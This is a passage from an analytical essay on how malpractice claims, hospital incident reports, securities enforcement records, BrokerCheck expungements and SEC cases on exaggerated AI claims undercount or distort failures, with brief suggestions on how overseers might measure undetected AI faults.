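Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.61 for whether an adverse event had happened, but only 0.24 for negligence. The statewide total could still be roughly right if the reviewers' mistakes cancelled out, but the judgment on any one chart is unreliable.

An overseer could use the same method on AI by drawing a random sample of a system's conversation logs, asking experts to mark the failures, and checking how many had led to a complaint or incident report. Kappa would measure how closely the experts agreed on what counted as a failure.

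### Negligent injuries that never became claims

*Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) matched the sampled New York patients with statewide claims data and found 47 claims. Only 1.53% of the negligent injuries had led to a claim, according to the summary on PSNet, which is published by AHRQ, a federal health research agency.

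Comparing the statewide totals gives a share of negligent injuries leading to claims that is more than eight times too high. Patients filed about 3,570 claims, and there were 27,179 negligent injuries. That is one claim for every 7.6 injuries, or an apparent share of 13%. But as Localio and colleagues pointed out, most of the claims in their sample concerned something other than a negligent injury. Two totals can't show how many failures were recorded unless someone also checks that they refer to the same events.

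New York had many malpractice claims in the mid-1980s, so the result might not have held elsewhere. Studdert, Thomas and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000), using 14,700 charts from 1992 in Utah and Colorado, where doctors faced about half as many claims. Reviewers found 161 negligent injuries, and 97% of those patients had not made a claim. The four who had were all in Utah, although 109 of the negligently injured patients were in Colorado. The estimated chance of a claim after a negligent injury was 2.5% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 4.9%).

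Reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to explain such a low rate. If half of the 161 injuries were not caused by negligence, four claims out of about 80 would still be only 5%. The researchers lacked data from some small insurers, but the companies that took part wrote about 80% of the malpractice policies in Utah and 90% in Colorado.

Studdert and colleagues (2000) compared the 109 Colorado patients who did not claim with 256 people who had filed claims over treatment in the same year. The patients who did not claim were 60 years old on average, and the claimants were 41. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of not claiming were seven times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for those aged 18 to 44, though the confidence interval was wide (1.7 to 29.6). The odds were also 3.6 times as high for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, as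 for privately insured patients, and 6.3 times as high for patients with a minor disability as for those with a major one. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody had checked whether the 256 claimants had suffered negligence.

Lawyers' fees probably explain much of the pattern. A malpractice lawyer usually takes a share of the award, and lost wages make up a large part of many awards. A retired patient has no wages to lose, so the case may cost more to bring than the patient could win. Yet in the New York charts, people aged 65 or over were more than twice as likely to be injured as people aged 16 to 44. A hospital could injure many elderly patients through carelessness and face very few claims.

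### Claims and payments without an error

Many claims also come from patients whose charts showed no negligence in the reviewers' judgment. In the Utah and Colorado sample, the reviewers found no negligence in 14 of the 18 claims, and no injury from treatment in ten of those 14. These counts are somewhat uncertain because nurses had screened out eight of the ten charts, so the doctors who judged injury and negligence never saw them.

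Claims without negligence would matter less if insurers and courts reliably refused to pay them. *Relation between negligent adverse events and the outcomes of medical-malpractice litigation* (Brennan, Sox and Burstin, 1996) followed 51 claims for ten years and found little sign of this. The patient won in ten of 24 cases with no adverse event (42%), six of 13 with an adverse event but no negligence (46%), and five of nine with a negligent injury (56%). The severity of the patient's disability predicted payment, but negligence did not. However, nine negligent injuries are too few to show that negligence makes no difference. Two fewer wins would have lowered the success rate for negligent injuries to 33%, the lowest of the three groups, and two more would have raised it to 78%.

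*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) was a much larger review with a more reassuring result. Doctors read the files of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers, along with the medical records, and judged whether a medical error had caused the harm. That standard is close to the legal idea of negligence but not identical. The table leaves out 11 claims that alleged only a failure to obtain informed consent or that the reviewers could not classify.

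| Reviewers' finding | Paid | Not paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from an error | 653 | 236 | 73% |
| Injury without an error | 145 | 370 | 28% |
| No injury | 6 | 31 | 16% |

Of these claims, 62% involved errors, compared with 81% of the paid ones. A record of only the paid claims is therefore more accurate than a record of all claims, but it leaves out 236 real errors, more than a quarter of those that patients had claimed for. Treating every unpaid claim as baseless would be wrong in more than a third of cases.

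Insurers or courts also paid a larger share of claims when the evidence of error was stronger. The share rose at every step of a six-point scale, from 19% where the reviewer saw little or no evidence of error to 84% where the reviewer was virtually certain of one. Payments averaged $313,205 for claims without an error, compared with $521,560 for claims with one.

About 94% of the payments came from out-of-court settlements. Among injury claims, an error was behind 82% of the payments made out of court and 78% of the 50 payments in cases that ended in a verdict. Settlements were therefore about as good evidence of error as verdicts in this sample, although they are usually weaker evidence. A register of verdicts alone would have left out nearly all the errors that led to payment without being noticeably more accurate.

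These figures may make the system look better than it is. The reviewers could see how each case had ended, and knowing that an insurer had paid may have made them more likely to find an error. Their judgements were also much more consistent for surgery (kappa 0.80) than for missed or delayed diagnoses (0.42). The sample had an unusually high share of severe injuries and academic hospitals.

Even so, errors were behind 62% of claims here, while negligence was behind only 22% in Utah and Colorado. The Utah and Colorado figure rests on 18 claims, so its margin of error is wide. The later reviewers were also looking for error, not negligence, and they had the insurers' files, which contain what investigators and experts learned after the patient complained. Studdert and colleagues (2006) mention earlier studies in which reviewers judged 40% to 80% of claims to be without merit.

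Few of the baseless claims looked like attempts to exploit the courts. More than half of the claims without an error had little or no evidence of one, and the injuries were no worse than in other claims. If lawyers were gambling on weak cases, one would expect them to choose cases with severe injuries where it was hard to tell whether there had been an error. Studdert and colleagues (2006) suggest that patients and their lawyers often can't tell what happened until a lawsuit gives them access to documents and experts. If so, some people sue to get an explanation that a good incident investigation might have given them.

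Learning about injuries through malpractice claims is slow and expensive. Claims ended an average of five years after the injury, and lawyers, experts and courts cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. A hospital could have replaced the equipment or staff involved long before the payment appeared in any register.

### How much a claim reveals

Researchers have usually taken the poor match between negligence and claims as evidence that lawsuits don't deter careless medicine. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* (2004) objects that this overlooks a familiar difficulty with screening tests. When a disease is rare, even a good test can produce more false alarms than correct results, simply because so many healthy people take it. Negligent injury is rare too. The Utah and Colorado sample divides up like this:

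| | Made a claim | Made no claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent injury | 4 | 157 | 161 |
| No negligent injury | 14 | 14,525 | 14,539 |

Most of the claims came from patients who had not been injured by negligence. But 2.5% of the negligently injured patients made a claim, compared with about 0.1% of everyone else, so the negligently injured were about 26 times as likely to claim. The paper's own estimate, from two large American studies, is more than 20 times. The rates would not differ this much if claims were unrelated to negligence.

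A claim is therefore worth following up for someone trying to find negligence. In this sample, 22% of patients who made a claim had suffered a negligent injury, compared with 1.10% of all patients. The absence of a claim is almost no evidence that a patient escaped negligent injury, since the rate among patients who made no claim was 1.07%. The first cell of the table contains only four patients, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the imbalance would remain even if they were off by a large amount. A regulator can reasonably use claims to choose which charts to read, but should not treat a hospital without claims as safe.

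### Doctors with several paid claims

Claims are more useful when several concern the same doctor. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) examined 66,426 claims paid against 54,099 doctors from 2005 to 2014, using the National Practitioner Data Bank. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the paid claims.

Chance alone would produce some of this concentration. If a million doctors all had the same risk and the 66,426 claims fell among them at random, most doctors would have none, and the unluckiest 1% would have about 18% of the total. The actual share, 32%, is well above that, so some doctors do run a higher risk than others, but the fair baseline is 18% rather than 1%.

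A doctor's higher risk of malpractice claims does not necessarily mean worse care. Doctors with two paid claims were about twice as likely to have another as doctors with one, but neurosurgeons also had more than twice the risk of internal medicine specialists, according to a summary in The Hospitalist. Brain surgery is dangerous, and the injuries are severe enough to lead to lawsuits. Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016) reports that claim-prone doctors also differed from their colleagues in age and gender. A hospital using claims to find its weak surgeons would need to compare each of them with others in the same specialty, and it would still miss those whose errors had hurt only people unlikely to sue.

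The data bank also omits unpaid claims, as well as payments hidden by the corporate shield. If large hospitals with good lawyers use the shield more often, their doctors will look safer than they are.

### Harm missing from hospitals' own reports

Incident reports include more of the harm than malpractice claims do, because they don't depend on a patient complaining or a lawyer taking the case, but hospitals still miss a great deal. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much they miss by reviewing the charts of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people of 65 and over, and then asking hospitals whether their systems had picked up the harm.

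Hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm to patients discharged in October 2008, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Every hospital in the study had such a system, and administrators said they relied heavily on it. They said staff had not thought of 61% of the events as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Administrators may prefer to blame a misunderstanding, but if they were right, more harm went unreported because staff didn't think it was reportable than because they forgot or were afraid.

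HHS OIG repeated the exercise for October 2018 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, 2025). Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events. Hospitals had missed 49% of those events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had definitely captured only 94, or 35%.

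HHS OIG considers this an improvement on 14%. It may be, but the 2012 figure was for incident reporting systems, while the 2025 figure includes other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the increase may therefore have come from people and software searching for harm rather than from staff becoming more willing to report it.

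Staff still disagreed with the reviewers about which events should be captured. They had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and capturing another 18% was not standard practice at the hospital. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, even though severe harm should be easier to recognise. They often did not act on the events they captured. Of 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

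Regulators learned of even fewer events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but hospitals had reported only five of these. They had reported seven others voluntarily, so hospitals are known to have reported only 12 of the 266 events to anyone outside, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organisations, which federal law protects.

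Some of the missing reports were about deaths. One patient arrived with sepsis and abdominal pain, waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and died. The reviewers thought the hospital should have reported the case to the state, but staff could not confirm whether it had. Another hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient already had it on arrival, although it had developed more than three days after admission. A mandatory reporting rule is of limited use if the people who must report also decide which events qualify.

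These percentages have a different base from those for malpractice claims. HHS OIG counted temporary and unpreventable harm, and found that 25% of Medicare patients had suffered harm during their hospital stay in October 2018. The New York study counted only injuries that prolonged a stay or left a disability, and included younger patients. Although 14% is about nine times 1.5%, that ratio is therefore not an exact measure of how much more complete incident reports are than claims.

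### Five reporting systems in one hospital

Claims and incident reports also contain different kinds of failure. Levtzion-Korach, Frankel and colleagues (2010), in *Integrating incident data from five reporting systems to assess patient safety*, compared five sources at one hospital, Brigham and Women's in Boston: staff incident reports, patient complaints, reports to the hospital's risk managers, malpractice claims, and walk rounds, in which executives visit the wards to hear about safety problems. To make the sources comparable, the researchers sorted every event into one of 23 categories.

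The five sources mostly identified different problems. Errors of clinical judgement were the largest category in the malpractice claims. Staff incident reports highlighted identification problems, especially mislabelled specimens. Walk rounds turned up faulty equipment and missing supplies, which might never lead to a claim because nurses replace a faulty pump before anyone gets hurt. Communication problems were common in both complaints and claims, the two sources that come mainly from patients.

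Much of this probably depends on who reports. Nurses filed most of the incident reports. Doctors filed only 2.5% of them, but half of the reports to risk managers. A nurse can see that a label is wrong, but may have no way of knowing that a doctor has overlooked a diagnosis. This omission is serious because *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Leape and Brennan, 1991), another part of the Harvard study, found that negligence caused 75% of injuries from diagnostic mishaps, compared with 17% of injuries during surgery. An incident system that depends on nurses could miss many of the errors for which doctors are most clearly at fault.

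Claims have the opposite bias, partly for a good reason. Drug complications were the most common type of injury in the New York charts, at 19%, but many drug reactions are nobody's fault. If a patient reacts badly to a correctly prescribed drug the first time they take it, there is no negligence to compensate, though the hospital may still want to know how often this happens.

The lack of overlap at Brigham and Women's can't be used to estimate how many events all five sources missed. According to CRICO, the hospital's malpractice insurer, the malpractice claims came from 1996 to 2006, while the other data covered 22 months. Many claims therefore could not have matched an incident report even if staff had reported everything. The study compared types of problem, and its result is convincing for this hospital, but a hospital where doctors filed more incident reports might have quite different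 results.

### Ranking English hospitals by their incident reports

England created a national collection of incident reports in 2003, and regulators began using each hospital's reporting rate to judge its safety. But a high rate could mean that a hospital had many incidents or that its staff reported them honestly. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, examined 5.88 million reports from 148 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run English hospitals. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and by 2013 they were filing more than a million a year. Care can't have become dozens of times more dangerous, so nearly all of the growth must have come from increased reporting. About 70% of the incidents had caused no harm, so the collection included many of the near misses that claims leave out.

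Howell and colleagues then compared trusts' reporting rates in 2011, which had a median of 5.87 reports per 100 admissions, with other measures of quality. The rates had almost no correlation with death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were (−0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1) or with patients' ratings of their care (0.09). Neither correlation was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that regulators should not use reporting rates to assess hospital safety.

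Reporting rates may still contain some information about safety despite the missing correlation, because the other measures are poor too. Adjusted death rates are only weakly related to avoidable deaths, and patients often can't tell whether their care was safe. But a regulator who wanted to rank hospitals by their reports would need evidence that the ranking reflected safety, and this study found none. An earlier review of case notes, which Howell and colleagues cite, had found that the national system picked up only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. When so few errors are reported, a small difference in willingness to report could easily outweigh a large difference in safety.

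The paper's summary also says that hospitals with more incident reports faced fewer lawsuits, but its tables don't support this. The correlation between reports and claims per bed was −0.15, with a p-value of 0.12, so a link at least this strong would appear about 12% of the time by chance alone. In the fuller analysis the p-value was 0.49. But trusts with more claims per bed filed more reports of actual harm. Staff may be more careful to record an injury when they expect the patient to sue.

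Staff surveys gave a clearer idea of what affects reporting. Trusts had higher reporting rates where more staff said that their employer encouraged reporting (correlation 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) or kept reports confidential (0.17). Rates were lower where more staff said that the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak and don't show causation. But they suggest that a trust that punishes its staff could get fewer reports and so rank better, which would mislead regulators.

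Howell and colleagues suggested requiring hospitals to report a few tightly defined types of incident nationally, which would make the counts easier to compare. For other types, they saw more value in the written descriptions and proposed that hospitals use them to study why incidents occur instead of how often.

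## Securities enforcement: detected fraud, hidden fraud and erased records

Nobody has managed to count corporate frauds the way doctors can count injuries in a random sample of hospital charts, because companies don't open their files to outsiders and the people who falsify accounts try to hide it. Yust notes in *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* that companies also rarely admit fraud and that trials hardly ever prove it. Researchers therefore start from cases already detected, many of which come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices American financial markets.

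### What the enforcement data contain

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of record. The SEC publishes enforcement releases about accounting and auditing misconduct, during or at the end of an investigation. Companies publish restatements when they correct accounts they have already issued. Shareholders bring class actions, joint lawsuits claiming that a company misled them. BrokerCheck, a public website run by the industry's self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), lists each stockbroker's jobs, customer complaints, settlements, criminal cases and regulatory penalties.

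The SEC's releases come closest to a pure sanction record. A restatement is more like an entry in an incident record, since a company can correct an honest mistake without any authority finding fault. BrokerCheck mixes penalties with untested accusations.

The SEC lacks the resources to pursue every fraud. From 2001 to 2014 it issued an average of 54 accounting releases a year, while shareholders filed 220 class actions, according to figures cited by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*. Class actions cover more misconduct, but about a third of those in one dataset concerned a company's silence about some other offence. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, for not revealing that its income depended on illegal price fixing, although its accounts broke no accounting rules.

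Almost none of these cases prove that anyone meant to deceive. Executives' liability insurance doesn't pay if a court convicts them, so they have a strong reason to settle before a verdict. Dyck and colleagues therefore call all the fraud in their data "alleged".

*Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff et al., 2017) reports that more than 150 academic papers had taken their samples from one or more of four databases of financial misconduct. Two list restatements, one lists class actions and one lists SEC releases. The paper compares them with detailed histories of 1,243 cases in which the SEC or the Justice Department had penalised a company for financial misrepresentation. The histories also drew on press releases, company filings and news reports, and contained about ten events per case.

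Each database left out, or effectively left out, between 13% and 61% of the events it should have contained. Depending on the database, the first entry appeared on average 109 to 1,008 days after the public first learned of the misconduct. At the upper end, a researcher comparing a company before and after a scandal would count almost three years of the aftermath as "before". Only 2.6% to 42.6% of the entries involved fraud, judging by regulators' charges. Tests of how companies changed around the revelation, repeated with a different database each time, produced the same result only 39% of the time.

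These comparisons concern misconduct that regulators had already penalised, so they show how badly the databases cover known cases but not how many frauds went undetected.

### Estimating undetected fraud from Arthur Andersen's collapse

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely, as did journalists and short sellers. Dyck and colleagues used this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting them.

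If F means "the company committed fraud", the quantity they wanted was

P(F) = P(F and caught) / P(caught | F)

The top of the fraction is visible in the data. The bottom, the detection rate, is not. But the same relation holds separately for Andersen's former clients and for other companies, and dividing one by the other gives

(share caught, others) / (share caught, Andersen) = [P(caught | F, others) × P(F | others)] / [P(caught | F, Andersen) × P(F | Andersen)]

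Two assumptions simplify the right-hand side. If fraud was equally common in both groups, the two P(F) terms cancel. If the scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, their detection rate is 1. The detection rate at other companies then equals a ratio of two observable shares.

The table covers companies with more than $750 million in assets. The counts for each group follow from the study's totals and estimated rates.

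| Evidence of misconduct | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud found by auditors | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting releases | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |

For class actions, 2.0% of the other companies had a case, compared with 4.2% of the former Andersen clients, a ratio of about 0.47. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which implies that two out of three frauds go undetected. This estimate combines the first two rows because new auditors are best placed to find those kinds of misconduct.

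The evidence supports the first assumption well. On eight measures of misconduct or its likelihood from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. The two groups also had similar rates of detected fraud from 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded. If Andersen's clients had been more dishonest, or in riskier industries, one would expect a gap in those years too.

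The second assumption is almost certainly false, which leads the study to understate hidden fraud. By one estimate, a quarter of Andersen's clients followed their audit partner to another firm, and those partners might not have wanted to expose past mistakes. If the scrutiny found only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the true detection rate elsewhere would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Enron's fall probably also made auditors more careful with other companies, which would make the normal detection rate look higher than it is and lead the study to understate hidden fraud further.

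The best-known result is that 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in an average year. This figure is the 3.4% of companies with a detected class-action fraud divided by a detection rate of 0.33. But that rate is based on restatements and auditors' discoveries, and using the class actions' own rate of 0.47 gives about 7%. Dyck and colleagues argue that 0.47 is too high because a new auditor would be unlikely to discover something like Sotheby's price fixing. They may well be right, but 7% is the safer lower bound. Some of the counts are also very small. If auditors had found fraud at five former Andersen clients instead of seven, the first detection rate would be 0.41 instead of 0.29.

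The detection rate for class actions falls from 0.47 to 0.29 at smaller companies. Lawyers who bring these suits, like those who take malpractice claims, prefer cases with large potential payouts. A record of lawsuits can therefore make small companies look more honest than they are.

An AI overseer could make this kind of comparison without waiting for an auditor to collapse. It could choose developers at random, examine their systems thoroughly, and compare the share with serious faults to the share whose faults came to light among the rest. Random selection would make it safe to assume that the two groups had similar rates of serious faults, but whether the examination found them all would still depend on the examiners' skill.

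### Misconduct that companies and the SEC already know about

Companies know about some misconduct that the public does not. For *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*, Soltes (2019) obtained confidential files from three multinational companies with an average of about 96,000 employees. The companies' own investigators confirmed an average of 128 cases per company in 2017, according to extracts in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. These included 18 cases of bribery and 16 of fraud, along with environmental violations and abuses of workers' rights.

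None of the three companies appeared that year in Justice Department, SEC or securities-fraud records. They had an average of two entries in Violation Tracker, a much broader public database of regulatory violations. The companies' own files contained 64 times as many cases as Violation Tracker did.

That ratio is not a detection rate, because a company might open a separate file for each employee who paid a bribe, while a regulator might treat all the bribes as one violation. The companies also decided for themselves which accusations were true. Still, if nine-tenths of the confirmed cases were too minor to interest any regulator, about 13 per company would remain, compared with two in Violation Tracker.

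Three companies are a small sample, so Soltes compared them with data from a large provider of hotlines for reporting misconduct. The provider's clients received 1.4 reports per 100 employees a year, which would be 1,344 reports at a company with 96,000 employees. About 18.5% of reports concerned corporate misconduct, and investigators confirmed half of all reports, which gives 124 confirmed cases a year. This is close to the three companies' figure of 128, but the calculation assumes that very large companies receive as many reports per employee as others do, and that investigators confirm reports of bribery as often as they confirm complaints about harassment.

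These files are much closer to an incident record than anything public, but regulators rarely see them. Companies treat them as highly confidential and often claim attorney-client privilege over them. Companies may benefit from reporting themselves, but Soltes found that in many cases their leaders choose not to.

The SEC also knows about many possible violations that it doesn't announce. Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues (2019), in *Undisclosed SEC Investigations*, used freedom-of-information requests to get a list of 12,861 formal investigations that the agency closed between 2000 and August 2017. In an average year, about 10% of listed companies were under investigation, while fewer than 1% typically face enforcement actions. Companies don't have to disclose an investigation unless the SEC brings an enforcement action. 19% of the investigations became public within ten trading days of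 opening, and 44% by the time they closed.

The gap between 10% and 1% doesn't show that nine out of ten investigations find nothing. Investigations last three years on average, so the same investigation is counted in several years' totals. The SEC also refused to release the subject or outcome of each case. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large companies commit fraud each year, but these may not be the companies under investigation.

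Many investigations seem to have concerned real trouble. The median company's shares had underperformed the market by 5.7% one year after an investigation opened and by 9.4% after two years. At companies with the worst outcomes, such as a later restatement because of fraud, senior managers sold unusually large amounts of stock around the opening date, before other shareholders could have known about the investigation. Blackburne and colleagues found no such selling at the average company under investigation.

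Size also affects which companies are investigated. The largest tenth of companies accounted for 20% of the years under investigation and the smallest tenth for 6%. This may not be bias, because large companies have more employees who could break a rule, but a regulator would still learn more about companies' size than their honesty from a list of investigations that wasn't adjusted for size.

The American government doesn't measure corporate crime rates, so *Corporate Crime and Punishment* tries three substitutes: suspicious-activity reports to the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, consumers' complaints about financial firms, and whistleblowers' tips to the SEC. All three rose over about a decade. More wrongdoing could explain the rise, but so could better-known hotlines and stricter reporting by banks.

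### Brokers who offend again

A record that misses most misconduct can still give reliable information about the people it lists. For *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) collected BrokerCheck entries for 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. BrokerCheck has 23 categories of disclosure, including personal bankruptcies. They counted only six as misconduct, including regulatory offences, criminal offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

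About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and the paper gives both a quarter and a third as the share of these who were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The pattern held among advisers in the same firm, county and year, so it doesn't just reflect dishonest firms or places where customers complain more.

Closer scrutiny could explain part of the difference, since regulators use BrokerCheck histories to decide which firms to inspect. But inspecting a firm would also tend to catch offenders there who had clean records. The rarity of misconduct is a more important limit on what a past record can predict. About 0.7% of brokers get a new misconduct entry each year, so a broker with five times that risk has about a 3.5% chance of getting one. An employer could reasonably supervise such a broker more closely, but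 would be wrong to expect another offence that year.

About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. Of those, 44% found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. Patients can't see doctors' records in the National Practitioner Data Bank, but anyone can look up a broker's record. Many of these brokers still found customers, and Egan and colleagues suggest that some customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households, and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents.

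### Erasing a broker's record

Brokers can ask arbitrators to delete an accusation, a process called expungement. It exists because BrokerCheck publishes many complaints before anyone has checked them, and a complaint can end up on the wrong broker's page. Under FINRA's rules, arbitrators may delete a customer's complaint only if it is false, clearly mistaken or factually impossible, or if the broker was not involved. Brokers cannot use expungement to remove criminal convictions or regulators' penalties, so it affects the accusations and private settlements in BrokerCheck but leaves the strict sanction record unchanged.

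*Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2020) found 6,660 requests, filed between 2007 and 2016, to erase accusations made by customers and firms. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. About 8% of all such accusations were erased this way.

Many of the deleted accusations may have had some substance. More than three-quarters of the successful requests followed a settlement. The researchers could find the settlement amount in only about a quarter of cases, but where it was known and above zero, it averaged over $200,000 in every year. These are large sums for accusations that arbitrators then treated as false or mistaken, although firms sometimes pay to end a weak claim. Customers who have already received a settlement have little reason to oppose a request, and arbitrators heard opposition in only 28% of the requests they granted, compared with 75% of those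 they refused.

In the first year after a successful deletion, 5.8% of brokers had a new misconduct entry, more than eight times the usual rate. This includes entries that they later had deleted as well. In the sixth year the figure was 3.0%, almost the same as the 3.15% for brokers whose earlier misconduct was still visible. Someone using BrokerCheck would have seen a warning only about the brokers with visible misconduct, although by then the two groups were about equally likely to offend.

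Honigsberg and Jacob put the risk for brokers with a deletion and no other misconduct on record at 3.3 times that of the average broker. Their underlying figures give 4.3 times the base rate. Deletion was associated with an extra 2.3 percentage points a year on top of a base rate of 0.70%, for a total of 3.0%.

The higher risk could arise even if arbitrators were right to remove the complaints, because brokers who attract borderline complaints might behave somewhat worse than colleagues who have never attracted one. To test whether deletion itself changed behaviour, Honigsberg and Jacob used FINRA's random draw of the list from which the parties choose arbitrators. Some lists contain more lenient arbitrators than others, so the outcome of some borderline requests depends on chance.

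Among these borderline cases, brokers who won a deletion later had 0.31 more years with an accusation than brokers who lost, including accusations they later had deleted. Much of the increase came from further successful deletions, so part of it may be brokers learning how to use the process. But deletion also changes incentives, because FINRA penalizes repeat offenders more heavily and a deleted accusation no longer counts. By one estimate, winning also made these brokers 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm, which gave them more time to offend.

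FINRA tightened the process in October 2023. When a broker files a separate request against a firm, without the customer as a party, three specially trained arbitrators must now all agree to grant it. FINRA chooses the arbitrators at random, and the parties can't reject any. The broker must file within two years of the end of the customer's case or, if the complaint never became a case, within three years of when it was first reported. State regulators receive notice and may take part in the hearing.

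Arbitrators still grant most of these separate requests, according to FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information*:

| Period | Accusations decided | Deleted | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62 | 38 | 61% |
| 2025 | 254 | 174 | 69% |
| January–February 2026 | 61 | 46 | 75% |

The shares are lower than the earlier 84%, but that figure covered every type of request, so the comparison is rough. A high success rate could also mean that the time limits and stricter panels now discourage brokers with weak cases. Repeating the earlier study would test this by showing whether brokers who win deletions still offend more often. Honigsberg and Jacob instead favour checking more accusations before publishing them and relying less on deleting them afterwards.

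### Reporting failures in stock-market computers

The SEC keeps an incident record for the computer systems that run financial markets. It adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, in 2014. According to the SEC, the rules apply to stock exchanges and certain other organisations that markets depend on, and cover system disruptions, intrusions into systems, and failures to make systems operate as the law requires.

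The duty to report begins when responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that an event has happened. Under eCFR's *Obligations related to SCI events*, they must then notify the SEC immediately, start correcting the problem, and follow up with a written notice within 24 hours. If a faulty software update stops trading for ten minutes, the exchange must report it even if its engineers followed every procedure.

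The SEC's reporting form also requires the exchange to estimate how many parties lost money and how much they lost. For disruptions and intrusions with little or no effect, the exchange can send a summary within 30 days of the end of each quarter. These summaries are the closest thing in securities regulation to a record of near misses.

Exchanges must tell affected members about some events, and all members about major ones. The eCFR defines an event as major if it has any effect on a critical system or a significant effect on the exchange or its users. Other exchanges with similar software may therefore never hear of a fault. The people who must report an event also judge whether it qualifies, as in the hospitals that failed to report patient harm.

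The SEC enforces these duties with penalties. In April 2021 intruders exploited a flaw in a device that gave remote access to the network of Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. The company took several days to decide that the effect was minor enough for a quarterly report. SEC staff, who were assessing reports of similar flaws, contacted it after that decision, on 22 April, and it then told them about the intrusion and the decision. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Charges Against Exchange for Alleged Failure to Inform SEC*, the SEC found that the company should have given notice as soon as it identified the intrusion, because it had not yet concluded that the effect was minor. The company settled in 2024 for $10 million.

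The company paid a penalty for reporting late, not for having a vulnerable device. Penalising failure to report, rather than what a report reveals, makes reporting the cheaper choice, provided the regulator has some other way to find out. In this case it had one only because the same flaw had affected other organisations.

### Penalties for false claims about AI

Regulation SCI doesn't cover most companies that sell or use AI. The SEC has brought "AI washing" cases against several of them, alleging that they exaggerated what their AI does or claimed to use AI they didn't have. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning on their personal data to choose investments. The SEC found that it had no such capability, so the case provides no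 evidence about how investment models fail.

Two cases from 2025 involved products that customers actually used. In January the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The company had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine. In April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $40 million. Saniger had told them that AI completed customers' purchases, but prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers made the purchases by hand.

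It is useful to know how often a person has to take over from an AI system, and without an investigation the public might not have learned this about Presto. But an engineer would also want to know why people had to take over. Presto's voice system might have struggled with traffic noise, strong accents or customers who changed their minds, and each problem would need a different fix. The SEC did not need to distinguish between these causes, because its case depended on what Presto told investors.

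If Presto had said from the start that people handled most orders, its software could have made the same mistakes without giving the SEC an AI-washing case. Conversely, a company whose system works well nine times out of ten can face a penalty for advertising that it never fails. A fall in AI-washing cases might therefore mean only that companies had become more careful about their advertising. To learn whether drive-through systems were improving, a regulator would need the number of orders, the share that needed human help, and a description of what went wrong in each version of the software.

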